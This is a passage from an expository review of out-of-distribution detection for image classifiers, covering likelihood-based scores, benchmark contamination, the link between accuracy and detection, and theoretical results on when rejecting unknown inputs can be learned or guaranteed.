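The blend usually falls between the two classes, where another known class may already lie. If cats have a value near 0 on some feature, horses near 10 and dogs near 5, an even blend of a cat and a horse looks like a dog on that feature. Training the classifier to label this blend "other" would teach it to reject dogs. Koch and colleagues therefore filter out blends that overlap with a known class. Blends of known animals also contain little information about what airplanes look like.

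### The likelihood paradox

A classifier learns which label fits a photograph. A generative model of the kind used here learns how probable the photograph itself is, and it can do so without labels. If it has learned the distribution of photographs of cats and dogs, a photograph of an airplane ought to be very improbable. The detection score is then simply

$$s(x) = \ln p(x)$$

This seems a more direct way to tell whether an input comes from the same source as the training data, because it does not depend on which features happen to separate cats from dogs.

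Hendrycks and colleagues tested this with PixelCNN++, a network that predicts each pixel of an image from the pixels before it. Multiplying the pixel probabilities gives the probability of the whole image. They trained the network on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of ten classes such as cats and trucks, and then gave it photographs of house numbers. It generally gave the house numbers a higher probability than photographs from CIFAR-10. The AUROC was 0.16, so reversing the score would have worked better. Li and colleagues list three groups that reported similar results in 2018 and 2019.

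An input can have a high probability without being typical. If a coin with a 60% chance of landing heads is tossed 100 times, the most probable single sequence is 100 heads. It is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails. But there are about $10^{28}$ sequences with 60 heads and only one with 100, so in practice nobody will ever see 100 heads in a row. A program that rejects improbable sequences would still rate 100 heads as the most familiar sequence.

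Something similar probably happens with images. A photograph of a house number often has large areas of nearly uniform colour, so each pixel is easy to predict from its neighbours. Fur and a cluttered background make the pixels in a photograph of a cat harder to predict. The model can therefore give the house number a higher probability even though none of its training images showed one.

Outlier exposure can reduce the problem. If $L(x) = -\ln p(x)$ and an image has *n* pixels, Hendrycks and colleagues use the penalty

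$$\max(0,\; n + L(x) - L(x'))$$

for a known image *x* and an outlier *x′*. It disappears only when *L* is higher for the outlier by at least one unit per pixel. But engineers then need examples of "other", which a model of the known data was supposed to make unnecessary. Other researchers have proposed different corrections, although Li and colleagues consider generative models poorly suited to the task as well.

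In a related method, Hendrycks and Gimpel added a part to their classifier that tries to rebuild the input from the network's internal features, and used the quality of the reconstruction as further evidence of whether the input was unknown. This assumes that a network trained on cats and dogs will rebuild an airplane badly. The method can fail in the same way as likelihood, because a plain, smooth image may be easy to rebuild whatever it shows.

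### Several checks instead of one score

All these methods reduce an input to one number, from which an operator cannot work out what is wrong with the input. *SeNeDiF-OOD* replaces the single score with a series of yes-or-no checks, each of which can use a different method. Its example is an app that identifies the architectural style of monuments. An early check can remove pictures that have nothing to do with buildings, and a later one can find monuments in a style that is not on the app's list. The response can depend partly on which check an image fails. After an early failure, the app might ask for another photograph. Images that fail only the last check may belong to a new style, so the developers could label them and add the style to the list.

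A known input is accepted only if it passes every check, so each threshold has to be looser than it would be for a single score. If four checks each accept 95% of known inputs and their errors are independent, only 81% of known inputs pass all four. Accepting 95% overall would require each check to accept about 98.7%.

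## How well do the rejection methods work when tested?

To test a detection score, researchers compute it for held-out examples of the known classes and for examples of classes that were absent from the classifier's training. They then report how well the scores separate the two groups, usually as AUROC and FPR95. Most datasets come with a test set that supplies the known examples, but researchers have to choose the unknown ones, and that choice has a large effect on the result.

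### Near and far unknowns

OpenOOD, a widely used benchmark, fixes the choice of unknown collections so that readers can compare results from different papers. It divides them into near collections, which resemble the known classes in meaning or appearance, and far collections, which differ more (Genç et al., 2026, *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*). When the known classes are those of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes, the near collections are CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, which also contain small photographs of objects. The far collections contain handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes.

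Near unknowns are usually much harder to reject. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports a method that accepts 60% of the CIFAR-10 images in this test but only 0.01% of the handwritten digits. *ICONIC-444* (2026), which introduces a dataset of 3.1 million images, includes results for GRAM, a score based on statistics from many layers of a network. With the threshold set to accept 95% of known images, GRAM accepted 36% of near unknowns, 20% of far unknowns and none of the unknowns classed as "extreme". With the threshold set to accept 99% of known images, it accepted 55% of near unknowns.

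Many methods have settings that researchers must tune, and the OpenOOD benchmark supplies a validation set of unknown images for this. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) follows that procedure. An engineer who has no examples of what users will send can't tune a detector this way, so a tuned method may do worse in use than in the benchmark.

### Known objects in the unknown set

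Early comparisons used collections of supposedly unknown images that nobody had checked one by one. Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected the collections commonly paired with ImageNet. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) reports that in some of them, more than half of the images showed objects from ImageNet's own classes. When a detector correctly accepted one of these images, the test counted it as an error.

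This kind of contamination can also rank a worse detector above a better one. Suppose 500 of 1,000 "unknown" images show known classes. A detector that rejects every true unknown and accepts 95% of the mislabelled images has a measured FPR95 of 475 / 1,000, or 47.5%. A second detector accepts 10% of the true unknowns, but it also tends to reject cluttered pictures and accepts only 70% of the mislabelled ones. Its measured FPR95 is (50 + 350) / 1,000, or 40%, so it appears better.

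Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore built NINCO, a collection of images they checked by hand. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) show how much cleaning may matter. They tested 21 detectors on EVA02-L, a large image network, and kept the best result for each unknown collection. The lowest FPR95 averaged about 23% over eleven uncleaned collections but was 12.2% on a pool of cleaned samples from those collections. Some of the difference may arise because the pool doesn't weight the collections equally.

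An unknown set can overlap with the known set even when it was chosen to contain a different kind of image. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) found the same photograph of an igloo in ImageNet's validation set and in Places, a collection of scenes that researchers had used as a far unknown set.

Balachandran describes another error, in a test on scanned documents that used memos as the unknown class. The classifier had trained on memos, and the detector had used them to learn what familiar documents look like. The detector therefore correctly treated memos as familiar, and its AUROC was 0.326, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. After Balachandran removed memos from the training data and retrained the classifier, the AUROC rose to 0.911. He then checked 24 standard pairs of known and unknown collections for signs of the same error. Only CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 showed any, which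 he attributes to the difficulty of that pair.

Test images that are supposed to show known classes can also show unknown ones. A recent relabelling of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images left 2,597 without any of the thousand listed classes. Rozumnyi and colleagues examined these and confirmed that 655 show something outside the list. One shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, but had the label "electric ray". They judged that 962 did belong to a listed class and could not decide about the other 980.

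They then used the 655 images as a new unknown set. With EVA02-L, the best of the 21 detectors accepted 65% of them, compared with 17% of NINCO. The images are difficult partly because the people who labelled ImageNet had already mislabelled each one, and more than half show a close relative of the labelled class, such as another breed. The 65% therefore measures performance on very hard cases, and a public upload form would probably receive easier ones.

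### OpenOOD in 2026

OpenOOD's ImageNet test has two near collections, SSB-Hard and NINCO, and three far ones: iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O. The table shows FPR95 for two networks. The results for Swin-T, a vision transformer, come from *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), which proposes a score called VNS, and the results for EVA02-L come from Rozumnyi and colleagues.

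| Unknown images | Swin-T, largest softmax probability | Swin-T, VNS | EVA02-L, best of 21 detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-Hard (near) | 81% | 70% | 33% |
| NINCO (near) | 61% | 42% | 17% |
| iNaturalist (far) | 37% | 15% | 1% |
| Textures (far) | 61% | 43% | 21% |
| OpenImage-O (far) | 49% | 26% | 6% |

The last column is optimistic because it uses the best detector for each collection, while an engineer has to choose one detector before the unknown inputs arrive. Even so, the gap between the networks is large, which suggests that the choice of network matters at least as much as the choice of score.

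The best method also depends on the network. On Swin-T, SCALE, which rescales a network's features before computing an energy score, wrongly accepted 85% of unknown images on average, while the 2016 baseline, the largest softmax probability, accepted 58%. On ResNet-50, an older convolutional network, SCALE ranked first among 21 methods in *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026). Researchers now often report results for each network separately, as Yahiaoui and colleagues do for ResNet-50, Swin-T and another vision transformer. OpenOOD results in 2026 therefore do not show one best method, and a ranking on one network is weak evidence about another.

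### Does a more accurate classifier reject better?

In 2022, Vaze and colleagues reported that classifiers with higher accuracy on known classes were also better at open-set recognition. If this held generally, engineers could improve rejection simply by training a more accurate classifier.

Krumpl and colleagues tested whether more accurate classifiers are better at detecting unknown images. They applied 21 detectors to 56 versions of ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet but with different training methods, using eight collections of unknown images. Detection improved with accuracy up to about 76%, the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, and then declined slightly. The rank correlation between accuracy and detection, which can range from −1 to 1, was 0.38 below that point and −0.08 above it.

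A correlation of −0.08 is close to zero, so the results are better evidence that further accuracy stops helping than that it does harm. The rise may partly reflect the effects of adversarial training, a method for making networks resist deliberately altered inputs, because most of the less accurate networks had been trained this way.

Their data do suggest one reason why accuracy can help. The largest softmax probability, as noted earlier, also tends to be low for known images that the classifier mislabels. Its AUROC was 0.907 when Krumpl and colleagues compared unknown images with correctly labelled known images, but 0.677 when they used mislabelled ones. If *a* is the classifier's accuracy, the overall AUROC is the weighted average

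$$\text{AUROC} = 0.907\,a + 0.677\,(1 - a)$$

An increase in accuracy from 76% to 86% would raise the score's AUROC from 0.85 to 0.875, even if the score became no better at recognising unknown images within either group. The same increase would not raise GRAM's AUROC in this way, because it was 0.897 for both groups.

Training methods that raise accuracy, such as blending pairs of training images or otherwise discouraging the network from becoming too confident, can also change what a score relies on. Krumpl and colleagues found that strong versions of these methods compress the network's features and narrow the range of its largest logits, so known and unknown images overlap more. SCALE, which depends on the strength of particular features, lost much of its advantage on such networks. GRAM and distance-based methods were more stable.

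The disagreement with Vaze and colleagues is probably smaller than it appears. They compared networks of different designs, and a more accurate design often has more capacity and better features. In Rozumnyi and colleagues' test on the 655 hard images, the best FPR95 was 80% for ResNet-50, the least accurate of the eight classifiers trained on ImageNet labels, and 65% for EVA02-L, the most accurate. But among four other networks with accuracies between 89.1% and 89.3%, the best FPR95 ranged from 69% to 73%. Accuracy is therefore a rough guide for choosing between designs but a poor one for choosing how to train a given design. However, Krumpl and colleagues studied only one design in detail and made only a preliminary check on vision transformers.

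### Do the methods answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues argue that better scores and cleaner benchmarks will not solve the problem. An output score measures whether the classifier is unsure which known label to assign, and a distance-based score measures whether the input's features are unusual. The engineer wants to know whether the input comes from a different source, which can have a different answer, as with the photograph of a cat and a dog on a sofa.

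Bayes' rule shows what is missing. Up to a constant, the odds that an input *x* is unknown are

$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{unknown})}{p(x \mid \text{known})}$$

Training data can help to estimate the denominator, but the numerator depends on what unknown inputs look like. Two photographs may be equally probable among pictures of cats and dogs, while one is a hundred times more probable among the other things that users upload. That photograph should be a hundred times more suspect, but the training data doesn't contain the information needed to tell.

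Li and colleagues tested output scores on 14 networks trained to recognise ImageNet classes, using three collections of unknown images. FPR95 averaged 66.5% for the largest softmax probability and more than 60% for the largest logit, the energy score and entropy, which measures how evenly the network spreads its probabilities. AUROC was around 0.6 when the known images were limited to those showing several classes. Output scores also performed close to guessing on photographs of striped textures.

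Distance-based scores failed in the earlier example of dogs shown to a classifier of airplanes, cats and trucks, with an AUROC of 0.537. Li and colleagues separate two causes of such failures. They use the linear classifier described earlier, trained on both known and unknown images, as an oracle, and attribute its remaining error to features they call indistinguishable. They measure the error due to irrelevant features as the difference in error between an ordinary Mahalanobis score and one limited to the most helpful combinations of features.

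For example, if the ordinary score has an AUROC of 0.70, the selected features raise it to 0.82 and the oracle reaches 0.93, then the total error is 0.30, of which 0.12 comes from irrelevant features, 0.07 from indistinguishable ones and 0.11 from other causes. In the vision transformers tested, irrelevant features accounted for almost all of the gap between the ordinary score and the oracle. An engineer can't remove these features in advance, because which ones are irrelevant depends on the unknown inputs.

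Li and colleagues also tested several common remedies:

- **Outlier exposure.** They trained a network on CIFAR-10 and taught it to be uncertain about images from other classes. It became better at detecting most unknown collections, but not handwritten digits. Its accuracy on images of known classes that looked different from the training data fell by more than 10%.
- **An extra class.** They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.
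- **Uncertainty about the network itself.** Some methods estimate how unsure the network is about its own internal numbers, for example by training several networks and measuring how much they disagree, and treat high uncertainty as a sign of an unknown input. More training data reduces this uncertainty, but there are just as many unknown classes as before. In a small experiment that estimated the uncertainty in a single network's last layer, detection became worse as the training set grew.
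- **Larger networks.** Even the largest one they tested, trained on images from across the internet, left more than 5% error from indistinguishable features on a difficult set of unknown images.

One of Li and colleagues' tests is less convincing. They gave a language model that classifies pairs of sentences new pairs drawn from image captions, and it accepted about 95% of them. But the new pairs have the same three possible labels as the training data (the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither), so they are a covariate shift. Accepting them may be the right response under Li and colleagues' own advice to distinguish detection from generalisation.

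### What the argument leaves open

A score that doesn't directly measure whether an input is unknown can still be useful if it usually separates unknown inputs from known ones. For example, EVA02-L with a suitable detector accepted only 1% of the iNaturalist images, which are photographs of plants. Li and colleagues explain why no score can be trusted on every kind of unknown input, but how well a given score works on a given kind has to be tested. Their average of 66.5% covers only output scores on particular networks and collections.

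They also concede that extensive pretraining over many classes "can be a useful intervention" and generally improves detection. A network that has learned to tell thousands of classes apart has many more features by which an unknown object might differ from a known one. In a small test by Bhatti and colleagues, the energy score had an AUROC of 0.87 with features from a network pretrained on images and captions, and 0.65 and 0.71 with features from two other networks.

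But pretraining can also undermine a test by teaching the network classes that are meant to be unknown. Li and colleagues saw AUROC jump for networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection from which the unknown images in that test came. Those classes were absent from the final list, but the networks had already learned to recognise them. EVA02-L had the same pretraining, so its FPR95 of 19% on that unknown set is weak evidence of how well it rejects objects that are new to it.

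Rozumnyi and colleagues give a stronger reply with their experiments on networks trained to match images to text. Such a network can compare a picture with the names of the known classes and with a list of other names, and reject the picture if it matches the other names better. When the list contained the correct names of the unknown classes, the best network accepted only 6% of the 655 hard images. When a language model had to guess useful names for the list, that network accepted 51%. Its features therefore contained most of the information needed, but the detector lacked the right names to compare the images with. This fits Li and colleagues' account of irrelevant features better than their account of indistinguishable ones.

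Balachandran's results fit the same pattern. With a corrected test, a classifier trained on both known and unknown inputs separated them with an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00 across 19 settings. Detectors that had seen only known inputs did worse. Li and colleagues recommend methods that directly estimate whether an input comes from a different distribution, but do not supply one. Any such method would need evidence or an assumption about the unknown inputs.

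### Apple leaves, cars and flowers

Shah's study of apple diseases tests the rejection methods in a setting closer to practical use. It uses 15,675 photographs of leaves, taken in orchards. The network was pretrained on ImageNet, and the unknown images showed cars, textures and flowers.

Besides the leaf photographs, the three remedies in the table used 1,600 varied images as examples of "other", none of them from the three test collections.

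| Method | Accuracy on leaves | FPR95, cars | FPR95, textures | FPR95, flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 93.4% | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Outlier exposure | 93.6% | 55% | 28% | 85% |
| Training with the energy score | 92.3% | 31% | 23% | 21% |
| Extra class for "other" | 94.4% | 0% | 0% | 0.1% |

Shah recommends training with the energy score and treats the extra class as an upper bound, because it requires labelled examples of "other" in training. But outlier exposure and energy training used the same 1,600 images as the extra class, so this requirement is not a reason to exclude it. However, Shah trained the network with the extra class from its ImageNet starting point, and applied the other two methods to a network that had already learned the leaf diseases.

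The near-perfect result seems to contradict Li and colleagues, who found that an extra class works only for unknown inputs similar to its training examples. The known classes probably explain the difference. All the known images are close-up photographs of apple leaves, so the network can learn what such a photograph looks like and reject everything else. Classes such as keyboards and porcupines have much less in common. The network had also learned features for many everyday objects during pretraining.

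Outlier exposure did not reduce accuracy in the orchard test, but Shah measured accuracy only on ordinary leaf photographs. Li and colleagues found that accuracy fell most on unfamiliar-looking images of known classes, such as distorted images, and the orchard result does not rule out a similar loss.

With most methods, flowers and cars were about equally hard to reject, although Shah had expected flowers to be harder because they look more like leaves. "Near" and "far" describe how similar things look to people, and a network trained to separate leaf diseases may represent them differently. The original network's features were still useful for rejecting flowers, since a score based on the distance to the five nearest training examples had an AUROC of 0.81. Shah gives two figures for the softmax score on the same test, 0.42 and 0.58, both clearly lower.

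The unknown images a grower is most likely to upload would show the leaves of another crop or an apple disease that is not on the list. Shah mentions other crops as a problem in practice but did not test them. The extra class may work much worse on such images, because a pear leaf has most of the features that distinguish an apple leaf from a car.

### Missing familiar features

Thomas Dietterich and Alex Guyer proposed the familiarity hypothesis in 2022 to explain why output scores detect unknown objects at all.

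A classifier might compute its logit for "cat" by adding contributions from three features: 4 from pointed ears, 3 from fur and 2 from whiskers. A clear photograph of a cat gets a logit of 9. An airplane has none of these features and gets a logit near 0, so the classifier rejects it. The wings don't affect the decision. If the cat sits on the wing of the airplane, its ears, fur and whiskers still add up to 9, and the classifier accepts the picture without any sign that it contains something new.

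The hypothesis predicts that output scores will work well for unknown objects that share few features with the known classes and badly for those that share many. Li and colleagues' results with dogs fit this prediction, since the dogs had most of the features that the network used to recognise cats. Krumpl and colleagues' results fit it too. If a score depends on how strongly familiar features respond, a training method that changes that strength should disrupt the score, as happened with SCALE. Neither result is decisive, because both would also be expected if the network had poor features for unknown objects.

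Standard benchmarks are badly suited to testing the hypothesis. Rozumnyi and colleagues included an image in their unknown set only if it showed no object from any ImageNet class. This rule prevents contamination, but it also excludes images like the cat on the wing, where a new object appears beside a familiar one. A detector can therefore do well on a clean benchmark and still miss every such object. This may be harmless for a classifier that returns one label per picture, but it matters more for a driving system that has to notice an unfamiliar object on a road full of familiar cars.

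### Inputs designed to pass as known

An attacker who can run the detector, or a close copy, can keep changing an unknown input until its score passes the threshold and the detector accepts it. Detectors generally resist this kind of attack poorly unless their designers prepared for it, and that preparation usually covers only limited kinds of change. Hein and colleagues' search, described earlier, raised the average confidence of four networks on altered noise to 100%.

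Images that happen to fool one network are less likely to fool others. ImageNet-O is a collection of unknown images that researchers selected because a ResNet-50 labelled them with high confidence. With EVA02-L and the best of Rozumnyi and colleagues' detectors, FPR95 on this collection was 18%, about the same as on NINCO. But an attacker can design images to fool the specific system in use.

Adversarial training makes a classifier's labels more stable when someone slightly alters an input. In Krumpl and colleagues' comparison, networks trained this way were less accurate, had less distinct logits and were generally worse at detecting ordinary unknown images. Their training protected the labels but not the detection score, so a defence designed for the score might reduce accuracy and detection less. For a face-recognition lock or a content filter, which some people have a reason to get past,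 an FPR95 measured on ordinary photographs is likely to understate how many unknown inputs get through.

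## Can the detection of unknown inputs be guaranteed?

Suppose two websites each need a program that recognizes cats and dogs, and both train it on the same photographs. Users of the first site also upload airplanes, and users of the second also upload foxes. A program that accepts anything with a dog's ears and snout works well on the first site but accepts foxes as dogs on the second. Rejecting every image that might be a fox prevents this, but on the first site it needlessly rejects real dogs. The training photographs are the same in both cases, so they don't show an engineer which version to build.

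A guarantee has to cover every kind of unknown input that might arrive, or at least every kind that meets a stated assumption, whereas a benchmark measures how a method performs only on unknown inputs that somebody chose. Much of the theory is about which assumptions are sufficient for a guarantee.

### Learnability

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends their conference paper of 2022, treat each website in the example as a possible "domain". A domain consists of a source of known inputs and a source of unknown ones. If a share α of the inputs is unknown, the program's overall error is

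$$R_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,R_{\text{in}} + \alpha\,R_{\text{out}}$$

In the simplest case, $R_{\text{in}}$ is the share of known inputs that the program rejects and $R_{\text{out}}$ is the share of unknown inputs that it accepts. With several known classes, $R_{\text{in}}$ also includes known inputs that the program labels wrongly. If $R_{\text{in}}$ is 4%, $R_{\text{out}}$ is 30% and a tenth of the inputs are unknown, the overall error is 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 30%, or 6.6%.

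Detection is learnable for a collection of domains if some training method, given only *n* known examples, comes within ε(*n*) of the lowest error that the chosen family of classifiers allows, on average over training samples. The bound ε(*n*) must be the same for every domain in the collection and shrink to zero as *n* grows. The method may know which domains are in the collection, but not which one it is in. Fang and colleagues mostly require the result to hold for every proportion α of unknown inputs, because known examples contain no information about that proportion.

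Fang and colleagues proved that no family of classifiers can learn to detect unknown inputs for all possible sources of data at once, unless the family is so limited that it allows no choice about what to reject. In ordinary classification, many families are learnable for all possible sources at once.

### When known and unknown inputs overlap

The first obstacle is that some known and unknown inputs may look the same. Suppose 30% of known inputs and 60% of unknown ones fall in a shared region where no measurement distinguishes them, and the program classifies everything else correctly. It can accept the whole region or reject it:

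| Share of unknown inputs | Error if it accepts the region | Error if it rejects the region |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 × 60% = 6% | 0.9 × 30% = 27% |
| 50% | 0.5 × 60% = 30% | 0.5 × 30% = 15% |

The better choice depends on α, which cannot be determined from the training data, so no method can approach the lowest error in both cases. If engineers know α, this argument no longer applies, and some collections with overlap become learnable, although the lowest achievable error is still above zero.

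AUROC does not depend on α, but overlap causes a similar problem for it. Suppose half the known inputs look like *x* and half like *x′*, while all the unknown inputs look like one of the two. If the unknown inputs look like *x*, a score that ranks *x′* as more familiar has an AUROC of 0.75, and the opposite ranking has 0.25. If they look like *x′*, the values swap. Without seeing an unknown input, an engineer has no basis for choosing between the rankings.

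### A gap too small to notice

Detection can fail even when no unknown input looks exactly like a known one. Fang and colleagues proved this for certain families of classifiers. For every input, the family must contain a classifier that rejects it. The family must also contain a classifier that accepts infinitely many inputs, and it must have a finite VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that the family can split into "accept" and "reject" in every possible way. A finite VC dimension is normally an advantage because it makes ordinary yes-or-no classification learnable.

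Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, proved a stronger result that holds for any family of classifiers. Their proof uses an example in which each input is a single number. In the first domain, the known inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The second domain is almost the same, but no known input falls within a tiny gap, and every unknown input is the same number *y* inside that gap.

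If the gap has width *w*, the chance that *M* training examples from the first domain all miss it is $(1-w)^M$. With 1,000 examples and a gap of 0.00001, this is 99%, so the program almost always gets a sample that fits both domains. If it accepts *y*, it accepts every unknown input in the second domain. To be safe, it would have to reject *y*. But because the gap could be anywhere between 0 and 1, it would have to reject everything, including all the known inputs in the first domain. A larger sample doesn't help, because there is always a domain with a smaller gap.

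The same example gives a minimum error. Suppose a method guarantees an average error of at most λ in every domain. It can then accept any particular *y* with a probability of at most about λ/α, or its error in the domain with a gap at *y* would be too high. In the first domain it therefore accepts at most a share λ/α of the known inputs, so

$$\lambda \ge (1-\alpha)\left(1 - \frac{\lambda}{\alpha}\right), \quad\text{which gives}\quad \lambda \ge \alpha(1-\alpha)$$

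If a tenth of the inputs are unknown, no method can guarantee an average error below 9%. A program that accepts everything has an error of 10%.

The example also disproved Fang and colleagues' 2022 conjecture that detection is learnable if the family of classifiers is learnable in ordinary classification and contains a classifier close to the best on both known and unknown inputs. In this example, a family in which each classifier rejects exactly one number meets both conditions and has a VC dimension of only 1, yet detection is impossible.

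The result rules out a guarantee that covers every domain where known and unknown inputs do not overlap, but it does not show that detection usually fails. Users are unlikely to upload only images that the classifier cannot recognize as unknown.

### Assumptions that make detection learnable

One way to rule out invisible gaps is to assume that only finitely many inputs exist. A program can then accept exactly the inputs it saw in training, and with enough examples it will have seen nearly all that matter. Fang and colleagues proved that for networks built from fully connected layers, detection is learnable for some network size when known and unknown inputs do not overlap if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital photographs meet this condition, but there are about $10^{7398}$ possible colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, so the guarantee has no practical value for them.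 Similarly, the zero-risk threshold in Bendale and Boult's theorem on open space risk may exist only for a program that rejects every new photograph.

A second result applies when the known inputs come from one of finitely many possible sources. With enough training examples, a method can identify the source. Detection is then learnable if and only if, for each source, a single classifier is close to the best both on known inputs and on every kind of unknown input that might accompany them. For the two websites, such a classifier would accept dogs and reject both airplanes and foxes, which is possible if foxes and dogs never look the same.

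A third result covers cases where unknown inputs are not concentrated in a tiny gap and known inputs are not extremely rare in any part of their own region. In these cases, detection is learnable if the family of classifiers has limited capacity and contains a perfect classifier for each domain.

Fang and colleagues present some of their results as theoretical support for the softmax and energy scores, but this support is limited. The theorems show that a large enough network with such a score can represent a good detector and that some training method would find it, but not that ordinary training, which rewards only correct labels, would do so.

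### Accept only what every possible domain allows

The definition Fang and colleagues use requires one sample size to work for every domain. Garov and Chaudhuri call this uniform learnability and compare it with a weaker, non-uniform version, in which the method keeps drawing training examples until it has enough for its domain. The method must eventually stop, but no one can say in advance how many examples it will need.

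A cautious program can check each input against every domain that could have produced its training sample, and accept the input only if it could not be unknown in any of them. The program then never accepts an unknown input, provided that the true domain is among those it checks, but it may reject many known inputs.

The procedure is easiest to follow if every unknown input lies more than a fixed distance τ from every possible known input. Suppose inputs are single numbers, τ is 0.1, and the training examples are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. The program can safely accept anything from 0.1 to 0.3, from 0.4 to 0.6 and from 0.8 to 1.0. It wrongly rejects a known input at 0.35 until the training set includes an example within 0.1 of it.

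If engineers also know a limit *R* on the distance between any two known inputs, they can calculate a sufficient sample size. Garov and Chaudhuri divide the space into *B* small boxes, each narrow enough that one training example makes the whole box safe. In *k* dimensions,

$$B \le \left(\frac{2\sqrt{k}\,R}{\tau}\right)^{k} \quad\text{and}\quad N = \frac{B}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{B}{\varepsilon}$$

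training examples are enough to keep the error below ε with a probability of at least 1 − ε. With *R* = 1, τ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, one dimension requires at most 20 boxes and about 2,400 examples. Ten dimensions require up to about $10^{18}$ boxes. This is a worst-case bound, and real data may occupy far fewer of them.

Without the limit *R*, no single sample size works for every domain, because the known inputs might fall into so many separate clusters that any fixed sample misses a large part of them. Garov and Chaudhuri proved that, for collections of domains this varied, no method with a fixed sample size can guarantee an average error below the smaller of α and (1 − α)/2. When a tenth of the inputs are unknown (α = 0.1), this bound is 10%, the same error as accepting every input.

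Their main results are as follows. Every row also assumes that known and unknown inputs do not overlap.

| Further assumption | Learnable if the sample size may depend on the domain? | Learnable with one sample size for all domains? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| Unknown inputs lie more than τ away | Yes | Yes, if the known region has a limited diameter |
| The density of known or of unknown inputs changes gradually | Yes | Yes, if the known region has a limited diameter |
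| The known region is convex | No, in two or more dimensions | No, in two or more dimensions |
| The known region is convex and its inputs have a density | Yes | No, in two or more dimensions |

The third row works for a similar reason to the second. If unknown inputs cannot occur at a known point and their density rises gradually from there, few of them can lie close to that point. For example, if the density rises by at most 2 per unit of distance, it can't exceed 0.2 within a distance of 0.1.

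In one dimension, a convex region has no gaps, so the program can accept everything between its smallest and largest training examples. In two dimensions, nearly all the known inputs might lie on the edge of a disc. Straight lines between training examples then touch the edge only at the examples themselves, so almost all the known inputs fall outside the region those lines enclose. If the inputs have a density, they can't concentrate on the edge like this.

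The fixed distance is probably the most useful of these assumptions, because it matches how many detectors work. Fang and colleagues note that under this assumption, if the space of inputs is also bounded and closed, nearest-neighbour detection approaches the lowest possible error as the sample grows. But engineers have to know τ in advance, and they can't measure it without examples of unknown inputs. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that the features of a suitably trained network often provide the separation, but in the earlier experiment on airplanes, cats and trucks, the features of unknown dogs largely overlapped with those of cats. Garov and Chaudhuri also say that the theory does not yet fully explain why detectors work as well as they do. They suspect this is partly because theorists study the worst possible domain, while nobody chooses benchmark domains to defeat a particular detector.

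### Using unlabelled inputs from the place of use

Engineers can obtain a different guarantee if they collect the inputs that users actually send, even without labels. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, study a yes-or-no classifier with labelled training examples from a source *P* and unlabelled inputs from any other source *Q*. The program may reject inputs. With high probability,

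$$\text{share of } P \text{ rejected} + \text{share of } Q \text{ accepted and mislabelled} \le \varepsilon$$

The formula does not limit how much of *Q* the program rejects, because rejecting all of it may be right. If *P* consists of lung scans from before 2019 and *Q* of scans that show a new disease, the program may have no sound basis for labelling any of the scans in *Q*. But the share of *Q* rejected can exceed the share of *P* rejected by at most the total variation distance between the two sources, which is the largest difference between their probabilities for the same set of inputs. If that distance is 0.3 and the program rejects 1% of *P*, it rejects at most 31% of *Q*.

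Suppose the correct answer is "yes" inside some interval and "no" outside it. If the training examples are labeled "yes" at 4 and 6 and "no" at 2 and 9, the interval must begin between 2 and 4 and end between 6 and 9. A program that rejects inputs in those two ranges and answers all others is guaranteed to make no errors.

The program needs the new, unlabelled inputs when every training example is a "no". The interval must then lie in a gap between neighbouring training examples, but it could be any gap. A program that may make at most three errors can decline to answer for inputs in any gap that contains more than three of the new inputs, and answer "no" elsewhere. It then mislabels at most three inputs, wherever the interval is.

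The general algorithm, Rejectron, works in a similar way:

1. It trains a classifier on the labelled examples.
2. It searches for a second classifier in the same family that agrees with the first on nearly all the training inputs but disagrees with it on many of the new ones.
3. It rejects every input on which the two disagree, and then repeats the search until it finds no such classifier.

Rejectron can protect a program even from an attacker who knows everything about the first classifier. A spammer who finds one explicit image that the filter mislabels can send it thousands of times. A detector with rules fixed beforehand will accept every copy if it accepts one. Rejectron can detect the cluster, because a second classifier that fits the training data equally well may label all the copies differently. Goldwasser and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten lower-case letters, once with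 repeated errors and once with capital letters mixed in. A simple version that doesn't use training labels achieved high accuracy and rejected mostly the repeated errors and the capitals.

The error is roughly proportional to $\sqrt{d/n}$, where *d* is the VC dimension and *n* the number of examples, compared with *d*/*n* in ordinary classification. With *d* = 100 and a million examples, the two rates give errors of 1% and 0.01%, ignoring constants and logarithms. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that the slower rate is unavoidable when the training and test examples may come from different sources.

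The guarantee assumes that every input has a correct "yes" or "no" answer, that the rule for determining this answer does not change, and that the family of classifiers contains this rule. An airplane has a correct answer to "Is this a dog?" but not to "Is this a cat or a dog?" The guarantee can therefore cover a separate yes-or-no classifier for each class, but not a program that must choose between cat and dog. Because the guarantee limits wrong answers, a dog classifier may still answer "not a dog" for an airplane instead of saying that it does not know the input.

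### Using a sample with a limited share of unknown inputs

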